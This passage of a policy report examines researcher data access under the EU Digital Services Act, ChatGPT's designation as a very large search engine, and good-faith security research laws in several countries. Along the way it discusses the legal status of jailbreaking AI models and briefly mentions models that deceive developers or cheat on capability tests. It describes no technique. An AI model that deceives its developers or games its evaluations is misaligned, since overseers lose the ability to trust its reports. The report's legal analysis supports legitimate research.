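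A foreign team can avoid the problem by asking for anonymous totals, which are not personal data, but totals would not show what the platform recommended to each teenager. Seiling and colleagues expect that many researchers outside the EU will not get access without strong European partner institutions. A Dutch university could handle the application and store the data, but its Indian colleagues could see the data only if they were named on the application and met every condition themselves. Even then, viewing it from India might count as a transfer. The partnership would work best if the Indian researchers travelled to the Netherlands or let the Dutch team handle the personal data.

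van de Kerkhof also worries about the opposite error, which is admitting a university that a government controls. He mentions Russia, and political involvement in universities in Florida. Such a university could meet the definition and then have to give European users' data to the state. The delegated act allows a coordinator to delay a request because of risks to the security of the Union, but it does not explain how to weigh those risks in the final decision. A coordinator could perhaps refuse under condition (d), on the ground that an institution subject to government demands cannot keep data confidential. That would be a reasonable use of the condition for viewing histories. It would also be a judgement about a country, and an honest professor there could do little to answer it.

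### Who cannot become a vetted researcher

Under Coimisiún na Meán's guidance, anyone may apply, including journalists, independent researchers, staff of non-governmental organisations and company researchers, but only applicants affiliated with a research organisation can succeed. The guidance directs the rest to public data.

Civil society organisations have the best chance of meeting this requirement. *DSA Recital 97* allows "research organisation" to include those that conduct scientific research primarily to support their public-interest mission. The Center for User Rights, a German civil rights project, advises that their researchers can qualify if the research is in the public interest. CDT Europe warned that, under the draft, civil society risked being "largely excluded" in practice because it was unclear what counts as scientific research, the data protection requirements were demanding,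 and many organisations use contracts that might not amount to a formal relationship with the researcher. The contract problem may be smaller than CDT Europe feared, because the recitals of both the draft and the final act accept "any other form of legal association" as an alternative to an employment contract.

That phrase may also help some unaffiliated researchers, since a fellowship or visiting post could be enough if a university grants one. CDT Europe had asked the Commission to expressly name fellowships, partnership agreements and joint applications, but the Commission did not. An unaffiliated researcher who finds no host cannot meet condition (a), whatever their record.

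Journalists have a weaker claim to vetted status, since a newspaper's main purpose is not scientific research. The ECPMF letter requested access to public data for journalists, not vetted status, and cited their record of using such data to hold platforms to account. Even for public data, Article 40(12) requires independence from commercial interests without defining it. A platform could argue that a reporter is not independent if their newspaper competes with it for advertising. A reporter at a nonprofit newsroom would have a stronger claim to independence.

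Companies fail both the affiliation and independence conditions. A marketing firm could describe almost any study of viewing histories as research on systemic risk, so excluding such firms makes sense. The same conditions would normally exclude commercial evaluation firms too.

The official reasons for restricting vetted status mainly concern what the data contains. Recital 97 emphasises personal data, trade secrets and other confidential information. CDT Europe, though critical of the draft, agreed that independence from commercial interests matters for impartiality. These concerns are serious, but they justify some of the conditions better than others. Privacy justifies requiring good security, which a coordinator could provide for an unaffiliated researcher through a secure environment that logs everything they do. Conditions (b) and (c) already cover the financial questions that impartiality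 raises.

The better argument for requiring institutional affiliation is that someone must be accountable for the data. A university can sign a data agreement, employ a data protection officer and remain responsible after a researcher leaves. This argument is convincing for large sets of viewing histories but weaker for non-personal data about a platform's moderation rules or experiments. Article 40 requires affiliation for both.

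The conditions may admit some bodies that few people would call researchers. CDT Europe pointed out that each coordinator would have to decide whether a government body can qualify. It had documented police and other agencies using social media data to monitor protesters and minorities. It asked the Commission to exclude law enforcement explicitly, but the final act does not. A police research institute could therefore argue that it qualifies. It would have no commercial interests to declare, but it would have to show that its primary goal was scientific research and promise to publish its results.

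Others meet every condition but lack the funding to apply. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers often need data to win a grant, but without a grant many lack the time and legal support to apply for data. This affects independent and early-career researchers most. Unlike a professor with a legal office and a permanent salary, a postdoctoral researcher on a one-year contract may be unable to wait eight months for an answer and have to choose a different question.

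## How the Digital Services Act rules have worked, and their extension to ChatGPT

Under Article 40, platforms decide which researchers get public data, and national regulators decide which get non-public data. Platforms have refused many researchers or given them only part of what they requested. Regulators have been slow to approve anyone since applications opened in late October 2025. From January 2027, researchers will be able to request ChatGPT data through both routes.

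### Platforms as gatekeepers

The best independent figures on access to public data come from the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a German project that collects researchers' reports of how their applications went. According to WIRED's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* (2026), platforms had approved 20 of the 46 applications reported to the project and rejected 14. TikTok had approved 11 of 13, while X had rejected 11 of 23.

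These totals are only a rough guide, because researchers report voluntarily. L. K. Seiling, who coordinates the project, thinks the true rejection rate is higher. TikTok says it approved 130 applications in the EU in the second half of 2025, ten times as many as the project has tracked for TikTok in total. According to *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026), Seiling and a colleague said in March 2026 that X had rejected about three quarters of applications. The two figures for X may differ because one leaves out undecided applications. Even so, the gap between X and TikTok suggests that a researcher's chances of approval depend heavily on which company is judging, although both are supposed to apply the same conditions.

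Approved researchers do not always get the data they need. Of the 27 people in Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) who had applied through a platform's own access programme, 2 received everything they requested, 16 received part of it and 9 received none. TikTok limits researchers to 1,000 requests a day, which it says can return up to 100,000 video and comment records. Duncan Allen of the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International told WIRED that such limits can make it impossible to study anything at scale. Researchers who compared the platforms' data with data they scraped (collected from public pages with their own software) have repeatedly found the platforms' data incomplete. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), a study based on a survey and interviews with 19 researchers, also reports significant problems with access.

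Some platforms reject applications on grounds that the DSA rules out, according to the talk that Bruns summarises. Some also demand information that Article 40 does not require. Researchers told WIRED that platforms interpret "systemic risk" narrowly. Most application forms require very secure storage, such as a computer with no internet connection. Adriana Iamnitchi, a computational social scientist at Maastricht University, says most universities lack such storage. This requirement can exclude poorer institutions even though the law does not mention wealth. Application forms also influence what researchers say they will study, so a platform can affect the research without refusing anyone.

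Platforms defend strict checks by saying that their data is sensitive. When the Commission was preparing its detailed rules, they argued that researchers could not be trusted and would handle data negligently. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, replied in a September 2026 keynote that the same companies regularly sell such data to customers (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). Her reply is a good answer for public posts but is less convincing for private data that no customer can buy.

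### The cases against X, Meta and TikTok

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Failures on researcher access accounted for €40 million of it, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). The Commission found that X had interpreted researchers' eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications badly and set tight limits on how much data researchers could obtain.

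The decision also helps define the wider class of researchers in Article 40(12). Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports the Commission's view that a platform may not price researchers out, refuse them because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract. This view brings Article 40(12) closer to the safe harbour that civil society groups requested in 2023, at least for researchers who meet the article's conditions. X appealed in February 2026, calling the investigation "incomplete and superficial", so the courts may still reject the Commission's reading.

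In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X promised to improve how it screens researchers, provide data free of charge, process applications faster and lift restrictions on scraping. X has six months to make these changes. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, had found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). Allen called the plan a step in the right direction but wanted X to be more specific about how it would decide who qualifies.

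AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of algorithms, says X blocked its research into AI-generated sexual images made without the consent of the people depicted.

The Commission's cases against Meta and TikTok are at an earlier stage. On 24 October 2025 it announced preliminary findings that both companies had breached their duty to give researchers access to public data, according to DW's *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations* (2025). It thought their procedures and tools might be burdensome and leave researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta says its tools are its most comprehensive yet, and TikTok says its tools comply with the DSA. TikTok approved most of the applications in the German project's figures but was still included in these findings, which shows why approval rates are a poor measure of access.

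A preliminary finding does not oblige a company to change anything. The Commission can then issue a final decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or the company can avoid the fine by making binding commitments (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, has already made such commitments.

### Researchers in court

Some German researchers sued X instead of waiting for the Commission. In April 2024, Democracy Reporting International and the Society for Civil Rights, a German nonprofit, applied to X for data to study political discussion before Germany's federal election. X refused in November. Democracy Reporting International sued in February 2025, the month of the election, and a court ruled that X should have granted access, according to WIRED.

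X later refused to give Democracy Reporting International data for research on Hungary's election. A Berlin court held that the researchers should have sued in Ireland, where X has its European base, but the organisation won on appeal. Suing at home is much easier for a small organisation. Even so, Allen said the cases had taken a lot of time and energy, and that his organisation had to consider whether suing was worthwhile each time it applied for data.

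Peers notes that the case law has not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA against large platforms in court. The German rulings are encouraging for researchers elsewhere, but they don't guarantee the same result. They also came too late to give researchers much time before the German election. Even researchers who win a lawsuit may win too late to study much of an election as it happens.

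### Regulators as gatekeepers

Regulators have received far fewer applications for non-public data than the Irish survey suggested. The 103 respondents who planned to apply within a year expected to submit 602 applications, 448 of them in the first six months. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, about 11% of the six-month figure. According to the European Commission, most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects that included illegal content, advertising and AI features. Respondents committed to nothing by saying they planned to apply, so the survey probably overstated demand, but the difficulty of applying must account for some of the shortfall.

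On 20 May a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access, though regulators were getting closer to granting it (Brandstätter 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In mid-September Weller said that coordinators had still approved nobody. She called them major gatekeepers who go through several rounds of questions with researchers before considering approval. By then almost eleven months had passed since the first applications, while the ordinary limit is 80 working days, or about four months.

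*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how the Irish regulator refused a data access application from two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities. The team wanted to study how people made money from political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied for public posts that TikTok's research tools did not reliably provide, as well as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 would work.

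They applied through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened, and Coimisiún na Meán refused them on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. They failed five of the seven conditions:

- They had not proved their affiliation, because they submitted documents in a language that the Irish regulator does not accept.
- They had said too little about their independence from commercial interests.
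- They had not shown that they could keep the data secure and confidential.
- They had not justified the data they requested or the period it covered.
- They had not explained how they would publish results while protecting personal data.

The failure on affiliation looks like a wrongful exclusion, because Goanta and Iamnitchi both worked full time at universities and a translated letter would have settled the matter. The other four failures are harder to judge without seeing the application. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and think strict safeguards are appropriate for such sensitive data. They had followed the standards of successful grant applications, then found that a regulator needs a file it can defend in court. They also applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance in February 2026, so later applicants should find it easier to avoid the same mistakes.

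They also found that applicants depend heavily on their institutions, and they now regard an application as coming from the university, with an individual researcher as its public face. An application needs the help of the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff, and two universities may need a contract dividing liability for a data breach. Applicants from small institutions may therefore easily meet the affiliation condition but fail the others because their institutions lack the staff.

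Nobody had received any data by September, so it was too early to tell whether the system could keep out dishonest applicants or detect misuse. The only drawbacks that can be measured so far are delays and refusals.

### What the Irish survey found about barriers

Coimisiún na Meán collected the survey's 116 responses between March and May 2025, before applications opened. It distributed the questionnaire through research networks and asked recipients to pass it on. Of the respondents, 82% worked at academic institutions and 12% at non-governmental organisations. The remaining 6% were independent researchers or worked for companies or government agencies. About 27% were outside the EU, including a few in India, Uganda and Brazil.

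| Expected barrier | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Secure and stable funding | 58% |
| The application process | 47% |
| Meeting compliance requirements | 45% |
| Legal, personal or safety repercussions of researching large platforms | 43% |
| Lack of infrastructure and legal resources in their organisation | 33% |
| Legal, personal or safety repercussions of the research topic | 23% |

Coimisiún na Meán says the survey was not a formal scientific study. Most respondents already had institutional backing, so the survey probably underestimates the difficulties of those without it. Only 16% had full funding for their planned applications, and 20% said their funding was still in progress or depended on getting the data.

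Security requirements could exclude many of these researchers. More than half expected to request data about individuals with names replaced by codes, which still counts as personal data, and 34% expected to request data that directly identified people. The regulator may require a secure processing environment for sensitive requests, but only 39% of the researchers had access to one. A shared secure European facility would help these researchers more than a broader definition of a research organisation.

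Access to data does not resolve the fear of repercussions, so many people who qualify for access may still want a liability shield.

In the same survey, about 24% of respondents expected to request data from outside the EU, another 36% would consider it, and 27% had no such plans. One reason for requesting it was to compare disinformation in different countries. The rules allow such requests, but applicants have to explain why they need the data to study a risk within the EU. A laboratory in India that wanted only to study Indian elections would fail that test, even if it met every other condition.

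### AlgorithmWatch and Google's AI Overviews

One of the earliest applications concerned Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary links in its search results. AlgorithmWatch feared that people would read the summaries instead of visiting the news sites that supply the information, and that those sites would lose the income they depend on. The DSA treats damage to media pluralism as a systemic risk.

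In late October 2025, the week the new rules took effect, AlgorithmWatch announced that it was asking Germany's coordinator for data on how many people still visited websites after a search and how many stayed on Google. Outsiders can test what an AI Overview contains. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, AlgorithmWatch describes finding several that named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor after he had left office. But only Google can count what all its users do after a search, so outside testing could not answer AlgorithmWatch's question.

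Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access for this investigation. But AlgorithmWatch has announced only that it applied, and twelve days after their article, Weller said that nobody had been approved. AlgorithmWatch had apparently requested the data but not received it. If its application is approved, that will show that a campaigning nonprofit can qualify as a research organisation in practice.

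AlgorithmWatch first tried to use Article 40 on 17 February 2024, for a study of chatbots before that year's European Parliament elections. The detailed rules were 20 months late, and the elections took place before they arrived.

### ChatGPT as a very large online search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to receive a DSA designation. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). That average was about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

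The DSA has no category for large AI services. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that a service counts as a search engine if people can use it to search more or less the whole web, and that ChatGPT has been able to search the web for several years. The search engine label therefore fits one of ChatGPT's functions well, but many people use it to write, code or talk about their problems without searching for anything.

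ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox have four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to meet their new duties, according to the European Commission's notice, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. News reports give conflicting dates, including the end of November 2026 in Stanciuc (2026), *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán will presumably decide applications for ChatGPT's non-public data. It was already responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services when it published its survey.

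### What researchers could ask of OpenAI

Vetted researchers could request internal data on how ChatGPT chooses, ranks and cites its sources, if they need it to study a systemic risk. A university team might ask how often ChatGPT sends users to news sites, much as AlgorithmWatch did with Google. Another might request the results of OpenAI's tests of a new search feature on some users. Researchers could also study whether OpenAI's measures against election misinformation work.

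The wider class of researchers has a right to whatever data is public on ChatGPT's interface, but it is unclear how much data that is. Anyone can see a public post on X, whereas ChatGPT generates each answer for a particular user. A researcher could argue that its search answers are public because anyone can ask the same question. OpenAI could reply that an answer does not exist until somebody asks for it.

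OpenAI's consumer terms forbid extracting output automatically. If search answers count as publicly accessible data, however, the Commission's reasoning in the X case suggests that OpenAI could not use those terms to stop eligible researchers from collecting the answers. A nonprofit could then use automated tools to ask ChatGPT search thousands of questions about an election and record the results. No court or regulator appears to have decided this.

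Some information will be available to journalists and hobbyists as well as academics, without an eligibility test. OpenAI has begun to expand advertising in ChatGPT across Europe, and Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the company will have to publish a repository of the advertisements.

The biggest uncertainty is whether any of these rights extend to conversations that involve no search. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election and then discusses whom to vote for. The DSA should apply to the request for names but may not apply to the discussion, although the discussion could influence the vote more.

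Vermeulen and Lemoine offer an argument for wider coverage. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they think the chat function could be a related system. The same model produces answers with and without web search, so it would be odd to examine its design only when it searches. But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking and not its messaging. The Commission will have to settle the question as it supervises OpenAI, and until then the company has a plausible reason to refuse requests about ordinary conversations.

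| What a researcher wants | Vetted researcher | Wider class |
|---|---|---|
| Figures on how often users follow links to news sites | Could request them | No right to them |
| Search answers to questions about an election | Could request records of them | Perhaps, if the answers count as public |
| Records of conversations about self-harm that involve no search | Doubtful | No right to them |
| The model's weights | No right to them | No right to them |
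| Permission to try to defeat the model's safeguards | No | No |

### What the designation leaves out

Article 40 gives researchers data about a service and its risks, not access to the model itself. Someone might argue that the model's weights are data, but OpenAI could object that releasing them would endanger its security and trade secrets, and a regulator would very probably agree. Researchers who need to examine a model's internal workings will have to get access some other way.

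Article 40 also does not protect adversarial testing, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. A vetted researcher might obtain OpenAI's records of past jailbreaks if they concern a listed risk. But the article does not authorise anyone to attempt new ones, and it does not stop OpenAI from closing the account of a researcher who does. Nor does it protect researchers who train a small model on ChatGPT's answers. Even if they may collect the answers, the article does not lift the contractual ban on using them to develop a competing model.

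The DSA's list of systemic risks excludes some questions that matter for frontier models. Researchers might be able to study a model's help with cyberattacks as a risk to public security, provided that the risk arises from the search service. A study of whether a model deceives its developers or cheats on tests of its abilities would be much harder to fit within the list, because the DSA covers risks in the EU from a service's design or use, and these faults may exist in the model before anyone in the EU uses it.

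The duties also apply only to designated services. ChatGPT's designation does not cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models through the API. Other developers' chatbots fall under Article 40 only if they are part of a designated service, as AI Overviews are, or are designated themselves. A researcher comparing ChatGPT with Anthropic's Claude could therefore have a legal right to data about ChatGPT but depend on Anthropic's goodwill for data about Claude.

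## Security research laws that protect anyone acting in good faith

Article 40 can give a researcher ChatGPT's records, but it does not permit anyone to attack the system to find its flaws. Some security research laws do. Those in the United States, Belgium and Portugal define who is protected mainly by conduct, so a self-taught hobbyist can qualify on the same terms as a professor. The drafters of these laws had routers, cars and company networks in mind, and the protection has more gaps for someone testing a closed AI model.

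### From qualifications to conduct in American law

Congress passed the DMCA in 1998 with several permanent exemptions from Section 1201's ban on bypassing access controls. Section 1201(g), the exemption for encryption research, covers people who obtained the encrypted copy lawfully, need to break the protection for their research, and tried in good faith to get permission first. A court also considers the researcher's training or job, any notice to the copyright owner, and how the researcher published the results. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, publishing results in a way that helps infringers or intruders counts against the researcher.

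The list of factors is not exhaustive, and a court may weigh them as it likes. A self-taught cryptographer could therefore qualify on experience, but would have to prove it to a judge, who may recognise a university post more easily. A lecture slide published by USENIX, a computing association, summarises the training and employment factor as "Researcher qualifications (Ph.D., job?)".

Good qualifications did not protect researchers from legal threats. In 2001, a recording-industry group warned Edward Felten, a computer science professor at Princeton, that publishing a paper on breaking digital music watermarks could expose his team to a DMCA claim. He withdrew the paper from one conference, went to court, and presented it at another conference a few months after the withdrawal.

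Congress also allowed for temporary exemptions. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt further kinds of copyrighted works for the next three years. The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban on circumvention harms lawful uses or is likely to. The U.S. Code's *Sec. 1201* requires the Librarian to consider, among other things, how the ban affects teaching, news reporting and research, and how circumvention affects the market for the works.

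In the 2015 round, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that the risk of serious liability would substantially deter security research, and that the permanent exemptions were too narrow and unclear to help. The Librarian granted an exemption that year. According to IP Intelligence Report's *The Give and Take of the 2015 Library of Congress Sec 1201* (2015), it covered good-faith research into security flaws in devices such as those designed mainly for consumers. It also covered cars and some medical devices. Unlike the encryption rule, the exemption did not include a factor about study, employment and training.

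The Librarian still bases eligibility on a researcher's status when the research involves copying films and books. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists two exemptions for text and data mining, and both require researchers to be affiliated with a nonprofit college or university, or to work under the direction of someone who is. The entry for security research mentions only good faith. One likely reason is that a text miner may finish a project with thousands of unlocked films, which a careless person could leak, while a security researcher usually finishes with a device they already owned and a description of its flaw.

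### The elements of good faith

The security exemption has grown since 2015, and its present conditions fall into five parts.

| Element | What the exemption requires | What it means for testing an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful access | The researcher works on a lawfully acquired device, or on another computer with the permission of its owner or operator | A closed model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer must agree |
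| Purpose | The researcher gets into the program solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw | Research on bias or false answers may not count |
| Care | The researcher works in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public | Using invented personal data and harmless targets would help |
| Use of the results | The researcher uses what they learn primarily to promote security or safety | Training a rival product on the answers would fail |
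| Copyright | The researcher does not use or keep the results in a way that facilitates infringement | Publishing a method for making a model recite whole novels could be a problem |

Of these, lawful access limits AI research the most. Someone who buys a router can break into it without asking the manufacturer, but a researcher who wants to bypass an access control on OpenAI's computers needs OpenAI's permission. The developer therefore decides who can use a rule that is meant to be open to everyone. A researcher who runs an open-weight model at home is in much the same position as the router's owner. Even on a closed model, the limit matters only for methods such as breaking encryption, because the Copyright Office thinks that ordinary jailbreak prompts need no exemption.

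The Librarian loosened the conditions in 2018 and again in 2021. The original exemption listed the kinds of device that researchers could study and required a "controlled" environment. In the 2018 round, Felten and Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argued that these and other limits significantly harmed lawful security research. The Librarian dropped the list of devices, so the exemption now covers computer programs generally, and removed the word "controlled". Researchers had worried that this word confined them to laboratories, even though some systems can only be tested properly where people use them.

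Until 2021, researchers also lost the exemption if they broke any other law. Someone who committed a minor breach of the CFAA would have faced a copyright claim as well. The 2021 rule removed that condition, although the exemption is still no defence to claims under other laws. The change probably helped unaffiliated researchers most, because most people working alone can't check a project against every statute that might apply to it, as a university's lawyers can. The Librarian kept the words "solely" and "primarily", so a researcher with mixed motives could still lose the exemption.

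GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) welcomed the change but noted that many exemptions expire unless renewed. Supporters have to seek renewal every three years, though the Office has made this easier. A research programme that takes five years to build may therefore lose its permission before it ends.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

The copyright exemption does not protect researchers from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), under which they can face prison. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that statute. The Department took its definition of such research almost word for word from the copyright exemption, but added research that promotes the security of online services, which makes the definition a much better fit for models that people use over the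 internet. The policy does not require a university post, a licence or American nationality.

The policy does not protect conduct just because someone calls it research. The Department gave the example of someone who finds flaws in devices in order to extort their owners. It also told prosecutors that breaking a website's terms of service does not in itself justify a charge, such as by using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them. But if a person has received and understood a written demand to stay away, prosecutors may treat any later access as unauthorised. A researcher who opened a second account after such a demand would have to rely on the policy's good-faith protection.

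The policy may not have changed what prosecutors do. Marañon (2022), in *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases*, quotes Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, as saying that the Department had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith security research. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes the policy as writing down a longstanding informal position. Even so, a researcher considering a project can show a written policy to a university's lawyers, who would give little weight to an unwritten practice.

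The policy binds only federal prosecutors. As Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* explains, it has no effect on civil claims, so a company can still sue a researcher under the CFAA over conduct that the Department would not charge. For someone testing a closed model, the most likely legal opponent is the developer. State prosecutors can also still bring charges under their own anti-hacking laws, and a later administration could withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

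### The 2024 request to cover AI research

The security exemption may not cover research on faults such as bias. In the rulemaking that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias. According to IPWatchdog, the proposed exemption would also have let them share their findings and methods.

Supporters widened the request to research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, this included harmful or undesirable outputs, such as biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing content. The request defined the research by its subject, whereas a status test like the one used for text mining would have excluded Tim Boucher, a self-described independent researcher. He urged the Office to grant the request, saying that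 people like him had too little legal protection when they reported bias or non-consensual content.

The main organised support came from the Hacking Policy Council, a group of technology and security companies, and from a group of academics. In a joint letter of August 2024, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) argued that the lack of clear protection was very likely deterring research, given how many people had signed an open letter calling for protection.

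Industries that rely on Section 1201 sent representatives to the hearing in April 2024. The transcript, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), lists AACS LA and DVD CCA, which license the copy protection on Blu-ray discs and DVDs; the Joint Creators, who represent copyright owners; and ACT, a trade association for app makers. Groups like these usually want narrow exemptions, since each exemption weakens the legal protection for their digital locks. The government was divided. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Register must consult, would have supported an exemption, according to Law360.

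The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. She accepted that research on trustworthiness was important but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to address it. Her main legal reason was that the harm to researchers came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201. Researchers feared losing their accounts, which a copyright exemption could not have restored. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that the Office found too little evidence that Section 1201 significantly deterred people from testing AI models.

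The first reason is convincing. If a jailbreak prompt does not breach Section 1201, an exemption from that section adds little for the person who types it. The finding about evidence is less convincing, because people who drop a project out of fear seldom leave a record of it. Researchers also could not have known that their methods were lawful until the Office said so in the same decision. Alger (2024), in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, reports that the Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked for this clarification. The clarification is useful, but a court could read the statute differently.

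None of the Register's reasons for refusing the exemption concerned who would qualify. A version that excluded hobbyists and covered only universities would have had the same difficulty with the cause of the harm. Congress would have to pass any law governing when developers may close an account, but developers could also commit to limits voluntarily, as some companies already do in policies modelled on the security exemption.

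The next round began in June 2026. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin for security researchers, noted that advocates could argue again for an AI research exemption. Petitions were due on 24 August. The U.S. Copyright Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Repair is the only subject of these classes that the Office's overview names, so it is unclear whether any of them covers AI research. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027 to reply. Any new exemption would run from October 2027.

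The existing exemption for good-faith security research will probably remain in place until October 2030. The Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions and intends to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew meaningful opposition.

### Belgium and Portugal

American researchers have to rely on both an exemption from one statute and a policy on another. Belgium and Portugal protect good-faith researchers in their computer crime and cybersecurity rules, which does more to prevent prosecution than the American approach.

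Since February 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's consent. Its parliament moved the rules into a new cybersecurity law in April 2024 and set firm deadlines for reporting. Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025, published in December 2025 and in force since April 2026, added an article on security research to the country's cybercrime law. Both countries made the changes alongside their work on the EU's cybersecurity directives, although the directives did not require them to give researchers immunity.

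| | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Any person or organisation | Anyone |
| Motive | No fraudulent intent and no intent to cause harm | Finding flaws in order to improve security, with no financial gain beyond ordinary professional pay |
| Proportion | Nothing beyond what is necessary to verify the flaw and report it | Nothing beyond what is necessary, no disruption of services and no damage to data |
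| Reporting | First notice to the system's owner and the national authority within 24 hours of discovery, and a full report within 72 hours | Immediate notice to the owner and the national authority |
| Afterwards | No publication without the authority's agreement | Deletion of any data obtained within 10 days of the flaw being fixed |

Portugal also bans particular techniques, including denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system with traffic until it fails), phishing, password theft, malware and social engineering. With such a list, researchers know the limits in advance, but it suits AI less well. For example, persuading a chatbot with a false story resembles social engineering, except that no human is deceived.

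These rules are stricter than the American exemption because reporting is compulsory, whereas in the American exemption it only counts in the researcher's favour. Sending an email within 24 hours takes a hobbyist little effort, so the duty probably excludes few honest people. It also creates a dated record, which helps distinguish someone who reported a flaw from someone who was caught with it. Belgium's control over publication is a heavier burden, because researchers can begin without permission but need the national authority's approval to publish.

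The deadlines are written as if a researcher finds one flaw at a time. A team that sends several thousand adversarial prompts to a model may find its first jailbreak on the first afternoon and 200 more by the end of the week. It is unclear whether each jailbreak starts a new 24-hour period or the whole pattern counts as a single vulnerability. A team that reported daily would probably be safe under either reading.

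A jailbreak also may not count as a vulnerability. The EU's NIS2 directive, which both laws implement, describes a vulnerability as a weakness in a product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. A prompt that makes a model reveal another customer's data fits that description, but one that makes it write a racist joke probably doesn't. Neither law requires a company to keep a researcher's account open, and Belgian immunity is of little use if a developer sues the researcher in California.

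Portugal's condition on money may treat people differently for the same work. An employee of a commercial testing firm may draw a salary for finding flaws, but a freelancer who looks for them in the hope of a reward may not qualify, even if the company receives the same report. Drafters had a good reason to exclude people who demand payment for their silence. But many independent researchers live on "bug bounties", the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, and for them the condition works a little like a test of employment status.

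Latvia may be the next country to pass such a law. On 29 July 2026, its Ministry of Defence opened a consultation on letting researchers probe the systems of essential service providers and critical infrastructure operators. The draft would allow a person to access data "only to the extent necessary for vulnerability discovery". A later issue of *Policy Pulse* describes the draft as basing protection on outcomes, not intent. That should make it easier to apply, because it is easier to prove what someone copied than what they were thinking. The draft would cover an AI developer only if it were an essential service provider or critical infrastructure operator.

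### Accreditation in the United Kingdom

Britain has no such protection yet. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation, and a good motive is no defence. The CyberUp Campaign, an industry group that wants the law changed, told Parliament in its *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) that the Act criminalises vulnerability research and the gathering of intelligence on attackers. In February 2026 the opposition proposed a clause that would have made ministers review the need for a statutory defence within a year of that bill becoming law (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026).

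By then the government had promised a defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said it would protect researchers "as long as they meet certain safeguards". The King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out planned laws, included the reform in a National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign called this "a genuine turning point", according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers*.

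A week later, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described the safeguards, citing people briefed by officials. The defence would apply only to British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, which grants chartered status to security professionals. About 300 people hold that accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the sector. They would have to do the testing personally, which rules out the usual practice of senior staff supervising junior staff or automated tools.

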